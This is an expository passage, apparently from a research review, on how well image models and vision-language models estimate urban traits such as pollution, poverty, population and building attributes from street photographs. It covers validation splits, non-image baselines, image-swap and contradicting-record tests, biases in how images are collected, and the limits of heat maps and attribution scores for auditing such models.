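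*City landscape in sight* (2026) used property listings to predict how people rate the views from windows, and its results were similar in random and blocked tests. For how much people preferred a view, R² fell only from 0.758 in random tests to 0.748 in blocked tests, although for how vivid they found it, R² fell from 0.628 to 0.562. The differences are probably small because the labels describe the view itself and not the district around it.

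Withholding larger blocks can expose problems that smaller ones miss. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found only a modest difference between random splits and splits by district. When they withheld whole provinces, their model found between 46% (Northern Province) and 94% (Western Province) of the poorest quarter of divisions.

Blocking does not completely separate training from test data, because places on either side of a block's edge are still neighbours. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) makes this point about images that record many wavelengths of light, and criticises designs that set the gap between blocks without considering how much ground the model takes in. For example, the satellite images that Pettersson and colleagues used in Africa are 6.72 kilometres wide. Two of them centred 5 kilometres apart, one due east of the other, share (6.72 − 5) / 6.72 ≈ 26% of their ground.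 With a 5-kilometre gap between training and test locations, the model could still train on images that include part of the test area.

Blocked validation can also be too strict. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) cites research that found it "grossly pessimistic" for estimating a map's accuracy across an already-sampled region. If a health department has surveyed half of a city's tracts and wants to estimate the rest, it will have data from nearby tracts, so a random split imitates its task reasonably well. An agency taking a model to a city without surveys needs the blocked result, as the pollution networks' failures in new cities show.

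### What neighbouring data predict without an image

A city cannot learn from validation whether images add anything to the data it already has. In October 2026, Tan tested this by comparing image estimates with non-image baselines for the same places. Three vision-language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash) estimated seven attributes from images alone. The baselines used the labels of nearby buildings, streets or areas, a city register, or the most common answer. For roads and buildings, Tan ignored labels within 50 metres because they might describe the same building or stretch of road.

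| Attribute | Best result without an image | Images alone, range of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Building type, accuracy | 58.8% | 72.2% to 77.3% |
| Building function, accuracy | 56.0% | 59.0% to 63.0% |
| Floors in buildings of 1 to 4 floors, within one floor | 59.3% | 86.0% to 92.0% |
| Floors in buildings of 15 or more, within one floor | 17.4% to 17.7% | 3.4% to 21.5% |
| Curb ramps, accuracy | 78.0% | 52.7% to 76.0% |
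| Road damage, balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 50.4% to 54.7% |
| Population, average error | 1.78 | 2.03 to 2.65 |
| House price, average error | 0.17 to 0.24 | 2.08 to 2.97 |

Images were clearly better for building type, which a façade shows directly. Predicting the type from nearby buildings was right only 28% of the time, so the table uses the most common type as the baseline. Images also worked well for counting the floors of low buildings, but photographs of tall ones usually cut off the roofline. Road damage is visible too, but the models rarely reported it. Their balanced accuracy was about 50%, which is what always answering "no damage" would have scored.

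The population and house-price tasks come from *CityLens*, which scores areas from 0 to 9.9 by rank, so an error of 1 is about ten percentile points. For population, predicting an area's score from the median of its five nearest areas gave an average error of 1.78, while the models' average errors from images alone were 2.03 to 2.65. The difference between the nearest-areas method and the best model, Qwen3.5 Flash, was within the margin of error. All of these errors are large. If scores are spread evenly, always answering 5 would give an average error of about 2.5, so the weakest model did no better than a fixed guess.

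The gap for house prices is much larger, but most of it comes from how *CityLens* made the labels. The benchmark gave each census tract the average value for its whole ZIP code. In Tan's sample from New York and Chicago, 68% of tracts had exactly the same value as at least one of their five nearest neighbours, and 46% had exactly the neighbours' median value. As Tan acknowledges, the comparison cannot show whether images capture price differences within a ZIP code. An image model would also score better on these labels if it recognised the ZIP code.

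Tan chose lightweight models so that repeating many comparisons was practical, and did not test the much stronger models that existed by October 2026. A stronger model would probably find more road damage. It might also estimate population better, but it could do so by recognising more places and recalling their statistics, so the comparison with neighbours would still be necessary.

Images add more when the nearest labelled data are farther away. For floor counts, images were about 5 percentage points more accurate than neighbouring buildings when the nearest labelled building was within 100 metres, and more than 30 points more accurate when it was over 400 metres away. After adjustment for building height, city and other differences, the advantage grew by 5.7 points with each doubling of the distance (95% interval 1.4 to 10.0). Tan found a similar pattern with a conventional classifier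 trained on labelled images. Moving from a random to a blocked split lowered accuracy for both sources, but more for neighbours, so the images' advantage grew from about 12 to 21 points. Images may therefore be worthwhile where records are sparse, even if they add little in a well-mapped city.

As a check, Tan asked the models how far each building was from the nearest hospital, which a photograph of the building does not show. The models did slightly worse with images than with coordinates on this question (20.4% against 22.4%), but 30 to 37 points better with images on floor count, building type and decade of construction. This is good evidence that they used the façades to predict those three attributes.

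Few researchers compare their image models with predictions based only on location or neighbouring labels. Tan reviewed 33 open-access studies published since 2020 that predicted building attributes from street images. Seventeen reported some kind of baseline and four used spatially blocked validation, but none reported a prediction based only on location or neighbouring labels. The review covers attributes such as height and building type, not health or poverty, and one person coded all the studies.

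Where no neighbouring data exist, researchers can test how much information about a location a language model already contains. *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping* (2025), a study of wealth in African neighbourhoods, gave a language model only a place's location and the year, and had it write a description. Predicting wealth from that description gives a baseline without images, although the baseline depends on what the model had already learned about the region.

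### City averages in CityLens

*CityLens* covers 11 indicators in 17 cities, including economic output, health, crime and transport, and adds a satellite image of each area to the ten street images. Liu and colleagues used three methods: they asked the models for the actual value of an indicator, asked them for a score from 0 to 9.9, and fitted a regression to their ratings of visible features. With the regression, the best R² for any of the 17 vision-language models was 0.52 for GDP, 0.37 for population and 0.24 for house prices.

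When the models gave values or scores directly, most R² figures were low or negative. The predictions were often close to the city-wide average or within a narrow range. A model that recognised the city but could not distinguish its districts would produce this pattern, but so would an uncertain model, so the pattern does not prove recognition. The prompt also told the models to act as a specialist in a named city, so they did not need to recognise it.

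A model that predicts only each city's average can score well if a test pools several cities, as the pollution studies did, but it explains none of the variation within a city. Single-city results are therefore more informative. In the GDP regression, R² was above 0.43 in Shanghai, San Francisco and São Paulo but close to zero or negative in Mumbai and Moscow.

Liu and colleagues tried a non-image baseline for house prices, giving one model only coordinates and an address. The model often refused to answer and sometimes recommended housing websites, so the test could not establish how well it could predict prices from location alone. The model's accuracy improved as the researchers increased the number of street images per area from one to 20, but additional images contain more clues to the neighbourhood's location as well as showing more of it.

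Further training on *CityLens* data from areas outside the benchmark raised R² to as much as 0.87 for building height, 0.64 for the share of people who commute by car and 0.54 for the share of residents with a degree. If those areas were close to the test areas, part of the improvement could come from learning which districts have high values, and a blocked test would measure how much.

### Replacing the image and contradicting the record

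Tan tested what the models respond to by replacing each image with one from another place and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Accuracy fell by 59 to 67 percentage points for building type and by 35 to 46 for floor count. The new answers usually moved towards the building in the substituted photograph, as they would if the models were reading the scene.

For the population estimates, Tan replaced all of an area's images with a set from another city but left the original city's name in the prompt. The share of estimates within one point of the correct score fell by 20.5 percentage points for Qwen3.5 Flash. It rose by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and fell by 3.4 for Gemini, both within the margin of error. Tan concludes that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini appeared to recognise the place instead of reading the scene.

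That explanation is plausible, but an unchanged score does not establish it. GPT-4o-mini's population estimates were so inaccurate with the right images that the wrong ones could hardly make them worse. Some predictions also moved towards the substituted city, so the images had at least some influence.

It would be more informative to measure how far each estimate moves, and to exchange images within a city as well as between cities. A model that relies on the city's name in the prompt would give the same estimate after either exchange. A model that recognises the city from its images would change its estimate only if the new images came from another city. If the estimate also changed when images were exchanged between two districts of one city, the model must be reading the scene or recognising individual districts. Exchanging images between streets in the same district would help to separate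 those two possibilities.

Tan also added a sentence to the prompt that was written like an official record and contradicted the correct answer. When this record gave the wrong number of floors, 87% to 99% of the models' answers were within one floor of the wrong number. Gemini and Qwen3.5 Flash followed the record most often for tall buildings, where the photograph showed least, while GPT-4o-mini followed it for buildings of every height.

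The road-damage result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini followed the false record on almost every street, while Qwen3.5 Flash followed it on 42%. But the record described a newly resurfaced road with no damage, and GPT-4o-mini had detected only 4.8% of the damage without a record, so it would have agreed with the record on many streets anyway.

Models' reliance on records can also contaminate labels. OpenFACADES, a public dataset of buildings, includes labels from a commercial model that was given each street image together with the floor count from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. For buildings with 16 or more floors, 97% of the released labels were in the same range as the OpenStreetMap count, compared with 47% when Tan's models had only the image. The commercial model had probably copied the OpenStreetMap count. A researcher who uses these labels to test an image model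 will partly be measuring how well that model agrees with the map.

Accompanying text can help a model without identifying the exact place. In New York, models given only written descriptions were 18.5 to 23.1 percentage points more accurate at naming a building's function when the descriptions included nearby points of interest. Replacing the address with a different one made little difference. When a model is given both an image and a detailed description, much of its accuracy could therefore come from the description.

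### A place name beside the same image

Place names can also change how a model rates a street's appearance. In *Geographic and perceptual bias in multimodal LLMs*, a study of more than 200 cities, Kim and colleagues (2026) added coordinates or city and country names to the prompt without changing the image. According to Tan, the models then rated African cities as less wealthy and less beautiful, and gave Asian and North American cities higher ratings.

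If a model lowers its wealth rating of a street after receiving the correct name of a poor city, the new rating may be closer to local incomes. But the rating is then partly an estimate about the city, so two identical streets in different cities would have different ratings. An agency could not use such a rating as independent evidence about the street.

False city names remove this ambiguity because they contain no information about the scene. *UrbanFeel* (2025) presented 100 street images as if they came from Cape Town, Kuala Lumpur, Mexico City, Milan, Paris or Washington. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL gave fewer positive ratings when the prompt named a city, while LLaVA-1.6 and DeepSeek-VL2 gave more positive ratings for most cities. Names from richer countries did not consistently produce better ratings, so a simple preference for rich countries does not explain the results.

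An agency can easily remove this influence by leaving the city's name out of the prompt, but a model could still recognise the city in the picture and make the same adjustment. Researchers could test for this by hiding signs and landmarks and checking whether the ratings change.

### The age and number of street images

How companies collect images can also give clues to a location. In *Street View for Whom?*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared the age of the latest Google Street View image with neighbourhood census data in Atlanta, Chicago, Detroit and Seattle. Richer neighbourhoods had older images in Seattle and Chicago. In Seattle, image age had a correlation of 0.28 with median income, 0.34 with home values and −0.28 with the share of non-white residents. Denser and more racially diverse areas tended to have newer images.

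The researchers call this pattern "digital redlining", although the outdated images are mainly of wealthier suburbs. In Detroit, however, income and racial composition had almost no correlation with image age. When Wang and colleagues put all their variables for the four cities into one regression, only income was not significantly associated with image age. Its correlation with image age in Seattle and Chicago may therefore reflect density, housing type or how people travel to work. The researchers also cite a 2013 study by Curtis and colleagues that found delays of several years disproportionately in poorer neighbourhoods. A model that learned to treat old images as a sign of wealth could therefore be wrong in another city or decade.

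Image age is also a weak clue. Squaring Seattle's correlation of 0.28 shows that it would explain only about 8% of the variation in neighbourhood income. A model could combine it with other clues, but image age alone could not explain the high accuracy of the income models.

The number of images also varies, even where Street View covers nearly every road. In *Artifacts of Idiosyncracy in Global Street View Data*, Alpherts, Ghebreab and Van Noord (2025) compared image density in 28 cities with an even spread across the road network. In Los Angeles, a suburban street in an area such as Beverly Hills can have 12 to 14 images, while a similar street in Compton may have only four or five. If a researcher used every image, the Beverly Hills street would count about three times as much in training. Averaging the images for each street would correct that imbalance, but the Compton average would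 have about 1.7 times as much random error, assuming errors in different images are independent.

Uneven coverage can have causes other than income. Amsterdam's municipality aims to photograph every neighbourhood equally each year, yet the centre has more images than it should. Alpherts and colleagues interviewed six people involved in the work and learned that traffic and obstructions often force drivers to return to the centre, which produces extra images.

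In Amsterdam, image resolution and season could also reveal which part of the city a photograph shows, whatever is in the scene. Since 2023, three companies have each photographed a separate area, using cameras of 100, 48 and 72 megapixels. One works from August to October, another from April to September, and the third from spring until summer. Alpherts and colleagues warn that models could overfit to differences in resolution, but they did not train a model to find out. Wang and colleagues did not test a model either, so the two studies show that collection is uneven but not that any estimate relies on it.

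### Traces of the camera

Evidence that networks can use such traces comes from general photographs. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 networks that convert images into features. They covered 95% of each photograph to hide its content, then trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the features. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time for every network trained on both images and text, and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance. Features from these networks could also be used to predict how strongly a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized, often with over 80% accuracy.

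As with income and race, finding this information in a network's features does not show that the network uses it. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Invisible Shortcuts* by changing the training data. They compressed photographs so that each category, such as a type of animal or object, tended to have its own compression setting, and varied the strength of this link. The stronger the link, the more the network's predictions depended on compression. Weak links did not noticeably affect its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but strong ones reduced it.

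Accuracy rose, however, when the test photographs had the same link between category and compression. A random split of Amsterdam's images could hide a similar problem, because the training and test images from each area would come from the same camera. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not use street images. None of these four studies trained a model to estimate income, health or crime, so it is unknown whether such models use camera traces in practice.

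A city could check by predicting its labels from the capture date, season and camera type alone. If those predictions were accurate, the city would need to test the image model on photographs from a different camera or season. Developers can also make models less sensitive to these traces by randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and converting some to greyscale during training, which consistently reduced sensitivity by a large factor in Stojnić and colleagues' experiments. These changes could harm a pollution model, though, because the network in Accra partly relied on haze and redness to detect particles in the air.

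## Heat maps and what they can miss

Replacing a whole photograph cannot show which part of it a model relies on, so researchers often draw a heat map, which marks the regions that a method identifies as contributing to the prediction. Heat maps are quick to produce and easy to look at, so a city that asks what a model has learned may well receive a few in reply.

### How the maps are calculated

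Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the class activation map in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It works for convolutional networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps. Each one is a coarse grid, and the value in a cell records how strongly one learned pattern, such as foliage or the curve of a wheel, appears in that part of the picture. The network averages each feature map over the grid, multiplies the averages by weights it learned in training, and adds up the results. If f_k(x, y) is the value of feature map k at position (x, y), w_k is its weight and Z is the number of cells, then, apart from any constant,

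estimate = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_xy f_k(x, y)

Adding up in the other order gives

estimate = (1/Z) Σ_xy M(x, y), where M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

M is the class activation map. Suppose a network that predicts pollution has one pattern for vehicles, with a weight of 3, and one for foliage, with a weight of −2. A cell with a vehicle value of 4 and a foliage value of 1 gets 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10. A cell showing a hedge, with a vehicle value of 0 and a foliage value of 5, gets −10. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it, typically with red for the highest values. Zhou and colleagues developed the method for networks that name objects, but it also works when the output is a number.

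Many networks do not end with this kind of average. For these, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed *Grad-CAM*, which replaces the learned weights with gradients. A gradient measures how much the output y would change after a small change in one cell of feature map A_k. Averaging over the grid gives a weight for the whole feature map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

heat map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

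If a network ends with an average, every gradient equals w_k / Z, so Grad-CAM gives the same picture as a class activation map, except that the scale differs and ReLU turns negative values into zero.

A Grad-CAM map of a poverty estimate marks the regions that raise the estimate and leaves blank those that lower it, such as a large garden. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to map the regions that count against an answer, and an auditor should ask for both maps.

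Both methods produce coarse heat maps. The grids in Selvaraju and colleagues' examples have 14 × 14 cells. The network that Suel and colleagues used for pollution shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 32, so its strip of four street photographs, 224 by 896 pixels, becomes a grid of 7 × 28 = 196 cells. At that resolution, a heat map can highlight a house separately from the car beside it, but not a window separately from its bars.

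### Where a cue is and what it stands for

A heat map shows where in an image a model responded, but not what it responded to there. If the heat map for a model that predicts illness highlights a house front, the model may have responded to peeling paint, the house's price, its age, or a style that builders used in only one district, and the map could look the same in all four cases.

Even so, a heat map can expose a proxy. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the same search but was only 82% accurate on a separate test. Grad-CAM heat maps showed that the network relied on faces and hair, and it was misclassifying female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added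 female doctors and male nurses to the training data, keeping the number of pictures the same, and accuracy rose to 90%.

In this case, the heat map showed only the location of the cue. The researchers knew what a face can reveal, could count the men and women in their data, and confirmed the explanation by retraining the model. Someone auditing a street-view model could follow the same steps if the suspected cue were, say, parked cars, but collecting photographs of rich districts that look poor would be much harder.

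Some proxies, such as haze, season, building spacing and camera resolution, affect the whole scene rather than a particular part of it. Suppose haze raises a pollution estimate by 0.05 µg/m³ in each of the 196 cells, for a total of 9.8, and a bus adds another 0.5 in each of four cells, for a total of 2.0. On a colour scale that runs from the lowest cell value to the highest, the bus would be bright red and everything else a uniform blue, even though the bus accounts for only 17% of the combined increase of 11.8.

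The highlighted region is also an imperfect guide to how the network's score would change if that region changed. Selvaraju and colleagues checked this by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and recording the change in score. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM's values, compared with 0.208 for class activation maps. The researchers took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation.

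### Roads, affluent houses and telephone poles

Suel and colleagues chose their pollution network partly because it ends with an averaging step, which allows class activation maps. They published examples from places where the label and the estimate were both high, with roads, cars and dense buildings shown in red. At middle and low pollution levels, the maps were harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the method may be inadequate, or that the network may have found no major source of pollution in the picture and correctly given a low estimate.

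The formula makes the second explanation plausible, because a low estimate can be the average of many small values, and a colour scale that stretches to fit them would exaggerate trivial differences. But a map that fails for technical reasons would look much the same. This ambiguity matters in practice because the networks' errors were particularly high in areas of low pollution, where an auditor would most need an explanation.

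An auditor who saw the published examples would probably have accepted the model. That would have been reasonable for ranking streets in London but a mistake in Accra, where the estimates had almost no relation to measured pollution. A red patch over a road doesn't show whether roads are a good guide to pollution in that city. The map also doesn't reveal errors in individual estimates. In the London example, the highlighted regions look sensible even though the label was 53.3 µg/m³ and the estimate was 76 µg/m³.

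Li (2025) provides a more mixed set of maps in *Modeling Urban Food Insecurity with Google Street View Images*. The study used about 25,000 photographs from 25 large US cities to classify census tracts as food insecure or not. A convolutional network turned each photograph into features, and a second component weighted the photographs so that informative ones would count for more in the tract's classification.

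Li presents some Grad-CAM maps as good and others as bad. The good ones highlight a modern, well-kept house and what seems to be a grocery shop. The bad ones highlight the road in front of an affluent apartment building, and the sky and some telephone poles. Li concludes that the network sometimes fails to extract meaningful information.

The opposite reading is at least as plausible. The labels come from a US Department of Agriculture atlas that flags tracts with both low income and poor access to supermarkets. Because income is part of the label, a network that focuses on affluent houses has learned a proxy for wealth. Telephone poles may also be informative. In the Utah study of patient records, diabetes and obesity were more common on streets with more overhead wires. A large area of sky is a sign of low density. Li sorted the maps by whether they showed what a person would expect, not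 by whether the network relied on those regions.

An auditor might have accepted or rejected this model depending on whether they saw only the good maps or only the bad ones. The examples are not a random sample, so they don't show how common good or bad maps are. The accuracy figures are more useful, and they give a city good reason not to rely on the model, whatever the maps look like. The model was right for 80% of tracts, while always choosing the more common answer would have been right for 72%. When Li kept Austin, Texas, out of training, accuracy there was 70%.

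### Maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working back through the layers. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heat maps should change. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

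Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures by discarding negative gradients, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

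The difference is hard to judge by eye. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as a picture fades in from a blank one, the outline of a bird was still visible after researchers had randomized several parts of the network. But when they took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the map's rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

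This casts doubt on an earlier result in favour of heat maps. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people maps from two networks that gave the same correct answers. When people saw Guided Grad-CAM maps, they rated the network with the better overall accuracy 1.27 points more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. Since Guided Grad-CAM later failed the randomisation checks, they may have been responding to how each network's design renders edges.

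Later work disputes how much it means when a method fails these checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the first check depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both checks to networks that locate objects, the type used to count cars in street images.

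These checks are easy to pass in any case. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first check to a newer kind of network and found little similarity between maps before and after randomisation. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The check cannot show this, because a method that used the weights to pick an arbitrary patch of the picture would also pass.

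### Planted shortcuts

A stricter test is to build a model with a known fault and see whether the maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray from one age group in the training set, so that a network could identify the group by the tag alone. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

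To confirm that a network used the shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other categories. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if adding it changed the classification to the planted category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the classification changed that way less than 10% of the time.

They then drew maps with four methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They compared the maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hospital tag.

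| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, tag visible: similarity to a map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network, tag visible: similarity to a map marking only the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| No tag in the image: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that the methods could mark a tag when the auditor knew to check an image containing one. The second row shows how often such a mark would be a false alarm, because the maps also marked the tag for networks that ignored it. For dogs, plain gradients matched the tag better in the normal network (0.76) than in the network that used the tag (0.71).

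The third row represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert this auditor. Their figures support this well for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps for the two networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75. The other methods' maps differed more, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But an auditor rarely has a fault-free network for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

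All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly. Of the planted shortcuts, blur most resembles the haze, season and camera differences in street images.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. For networks that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps therefore made people somewhat more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. The median fell below 3 only among people who received the warning and saw scores for named concepts, a different type of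 explanation.

### Telling an abnormal network from a normal one

The planted-shortcut study did not include Grad-CAM, but Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested it in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained 12 normal networks on a large collection of everyday images, with only the random starting point differing between them, and assembled 24 abnormal networks of the same design. For each of 50 images, they calculated

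anomaly score = (average distance from the abnormal network's map to the normal networks' maps) / (average distance between the normal networks' maps)

A method detected an abnormal network if its average score was higher than that of every normal network.

| What was unusual about the training | Networks | Detected with Grad-CAM | Detected with Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, altered textures or deliberately misleading images | 10 | 9 | 10 |
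| A hidden trigger that forces a wrong answer | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| The category's number printed in the corner of some or all images | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One category missing | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the ten networks in the first row had noticeably lower accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed them without a heat map. The other 14 are more like a model that relies on a proxy, since most had nearly normal accuracy on standard images. Grad-CAM detected four of these 14, and Integrated Gradients detected five.

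Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the maps were most unusual for the images that triggered the abnormal behaviour. They measured the chance that such an image had a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%, and anything from 40% to 60% is indistinguishable from guessing. Grad-CAM scored 95% to 99% for the hidden triggers, but only 53% to 55% for the printed numbers, which are closer to a proxy because they accompany the correct answer in training.

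The researchers designed these tests to be easy, so they treat failure as strong evidence against a method and success as only weak evidence for it. A city auditor would not have 12 normal networks for comparison. Training one would also be hard, because the city's photographs and health records come from a place where income and illness are correlated.

### What attribution scores cannot establish

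Some of these failures follow from the mathematics. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which credits each input with its average effect when added to combinations of the others. Both methods are complete, which means that the scores φ_j add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction for some baseline:

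Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

They are also linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have had on its own.

A method can have these properties without showing what an auditor usually wants to know, which is how the estimate would change if the street changed. Suppose two models estimate income from the share of a photograph that trees fill. Both give an estimate of zero for a photograph without trees, which serves as the baseline. The first model's estimate rises steadily, reaching 0.5 at 50% trees. The second model's estimate rises to 0.8 at 30% trees, then falls to 0.5 at 50%. For a street with 50% trees, a complete method must give trees a score of 0.5 in both models, even though planting more trees would raise the first estimate and lower the second.

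Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is a general problem for any sufficiently flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks. Suppose an auditor uses the scores to decide whether a model responds to changes in a feature. Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that does not, each in the worst case. For complete and linear methods,

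specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the scores are not guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem doesn't rule out that they work on typical models. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of three image collections, and every method they tried, including plain gradients, did about as well as guessing. The experiment changed single pixels, which matter little in a street photograph, so it is weaker evidence about whole houses or roads.

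The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM. But the cells of a class activation map add up to the estimate, which resembles completeness, so similar caution seems sensible. A cell's value is its share of the current estimate, which may differ from how much the estimate would change if the house in that cell were repainted.

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to change the input many times and observe the output. If each random change has at least a probability p of revealing that the model responds to a feature, n changes will reveal it with a probability of at least

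1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, about 230 changes are enough for a 90% chance. The number of evaluations needed can grow quickly when several features must change together. It was roughly 20,000 in the researchers' example with ten pixels.

Another limit affects studies that first convert images into named features, such as the shares of trees and façades, and then rank the features by importance. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to a single model, stay stable when the model is retrained, and include every feature. When two features are interchangeable, retraining the same model on the same data with a different random seed reverses their order half the time.

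When two features are correlated, one can look much more important than the other. For a common type of model built from many small decision trees, an idealised calculation gives a ratio of 1 / (1 − ρ²) between their importance scores, where ρ is the correlation between the features. At ρ = 0.9, one feature looks about five times as important as the other, and retraining may reverse their order. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models makes the result stable, but interchangeable features then tie.

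Trees and well-kept façades both tend to follow income, so an audit that attributes a poverty estimate to one of them could attribute it to the other next month. Reporting a tie is less satisfying but more accurate. It would also be enough for many decisions, because a city worried about a wealth proxy does not need to know which sign of wealth the model relies on more.

### From X-rays to streets

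The planted shortcuts were in images of X-rays, dogs and everyday objects. Street scenes differ in ways that mostly make an audit harder. A hospital tag is small, sharp-edged and unrelated to a child's age, whereas wealth is visible in dozens of places at once and may itself affect health. If Grad-CAM usually misses a number printed in the corner of a picture, there is little reason to expect it to isolate signs of wealth, although this is inferred from the study designs and has not been measured.

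City auditors have an advantage over the participants who received no warning, because they already have good reason to suspect wealth, race, density and location and can choose images to test each suspicion. But the false alarms remain a problem. A car is both a source of exhaust and a sign of its owner's income, so when a heat map highlights cars, the pollution model may be using either signal.

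Researchers could adapt the planted-shortcut design to street photographs fairly easily. They could slightly blur the training photographs from high-income tracts, confirm that blurring a new photograph changes the model's estimate, and then give auditors the heat maps without telling them about the blur. If the auditors missed it, the city would know not to treat clean-looking maps as evidence that a model is free of proxies. The Amsterdam photographs would be a good starting point because different companies took them with cameras of different resolution.

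Developers also need to choose images more carefully than in the published examples. A tract's estimate may be an average over hundreds of photographs, but each heat map covers only one. An auditor can learn much more from heat maps for a random sample, including places where the model was badly wrong, than from a few hand-picked maps with roads highlighted in red.

An outside auditor cannot draw these maps for some newer models. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM require the network's internal values, and OpenAI does not provide those for GPT-4o, the model used to estimate poverty in Phoenix. The auditor can still alter a photograph, submit it again and compare the two estimates.

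## Explanations by named objects, concepts and edited images

Viewers of a heat map have to guess which cue a model responded to, while other audits describe the cue in words. Some models use only features that already have names, such as the number of street lights. For models without named features, researchers can compare the internal features with known quantities, or edit an image in a way they can describe and see how the estimate changes.

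### Counting street lights in India and Kenya

*Predicting Livelihood Indicators from Community-Generated Street-Level Imagery* (Lee, Grosz and colleagues, 2020) estimated wealth, population and women's body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) from photographs that volunteers had uploaded to Mapillary, a public collection of street images. The study used 1,121,444 images from 7,117 survey clusters in India and 156,756 from 1,071 clusters in Kenya. The researchers used a segmentation network to look for 65 kinds of object or surface, including cars, billboards, manholes and bare ground. They added up the counts for each cluster and used the totals to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

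For wealth and women's BMI, the counts explained at least as much of the variation as the photographs. For wealth, the forest trained on the counts reached an R² of 0.52 in India and 0.50 in Kenya, compared with 0.51 and 0.39 for a convolutional network trained on whole photographs. For BMI, which was available only in India, the forest reached 0.54 and the network 0.52. The network predicted population better, reaching 0.85 against the forest's 0.79 in India and 0.90 against 0.81 in Kenya. A non-image baseline, the average of the 1,000 nearest clusters, explained only 16% of the variation in wealth. But Kenya had only 1,071 clusters, so the baseline there was close to a national average. Averaging the nearest five or ten clusters would have been a much harder test.

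To find the most predictive features, Lee and colleagues shuffled each feature's values among the clusters and measured how much accuracy fell. Vehicles, street lights, traffic lights, construction and bare ground were important for predicting poverty. Street lights, manholes and billboards were the most important features for predicting women's BMI.

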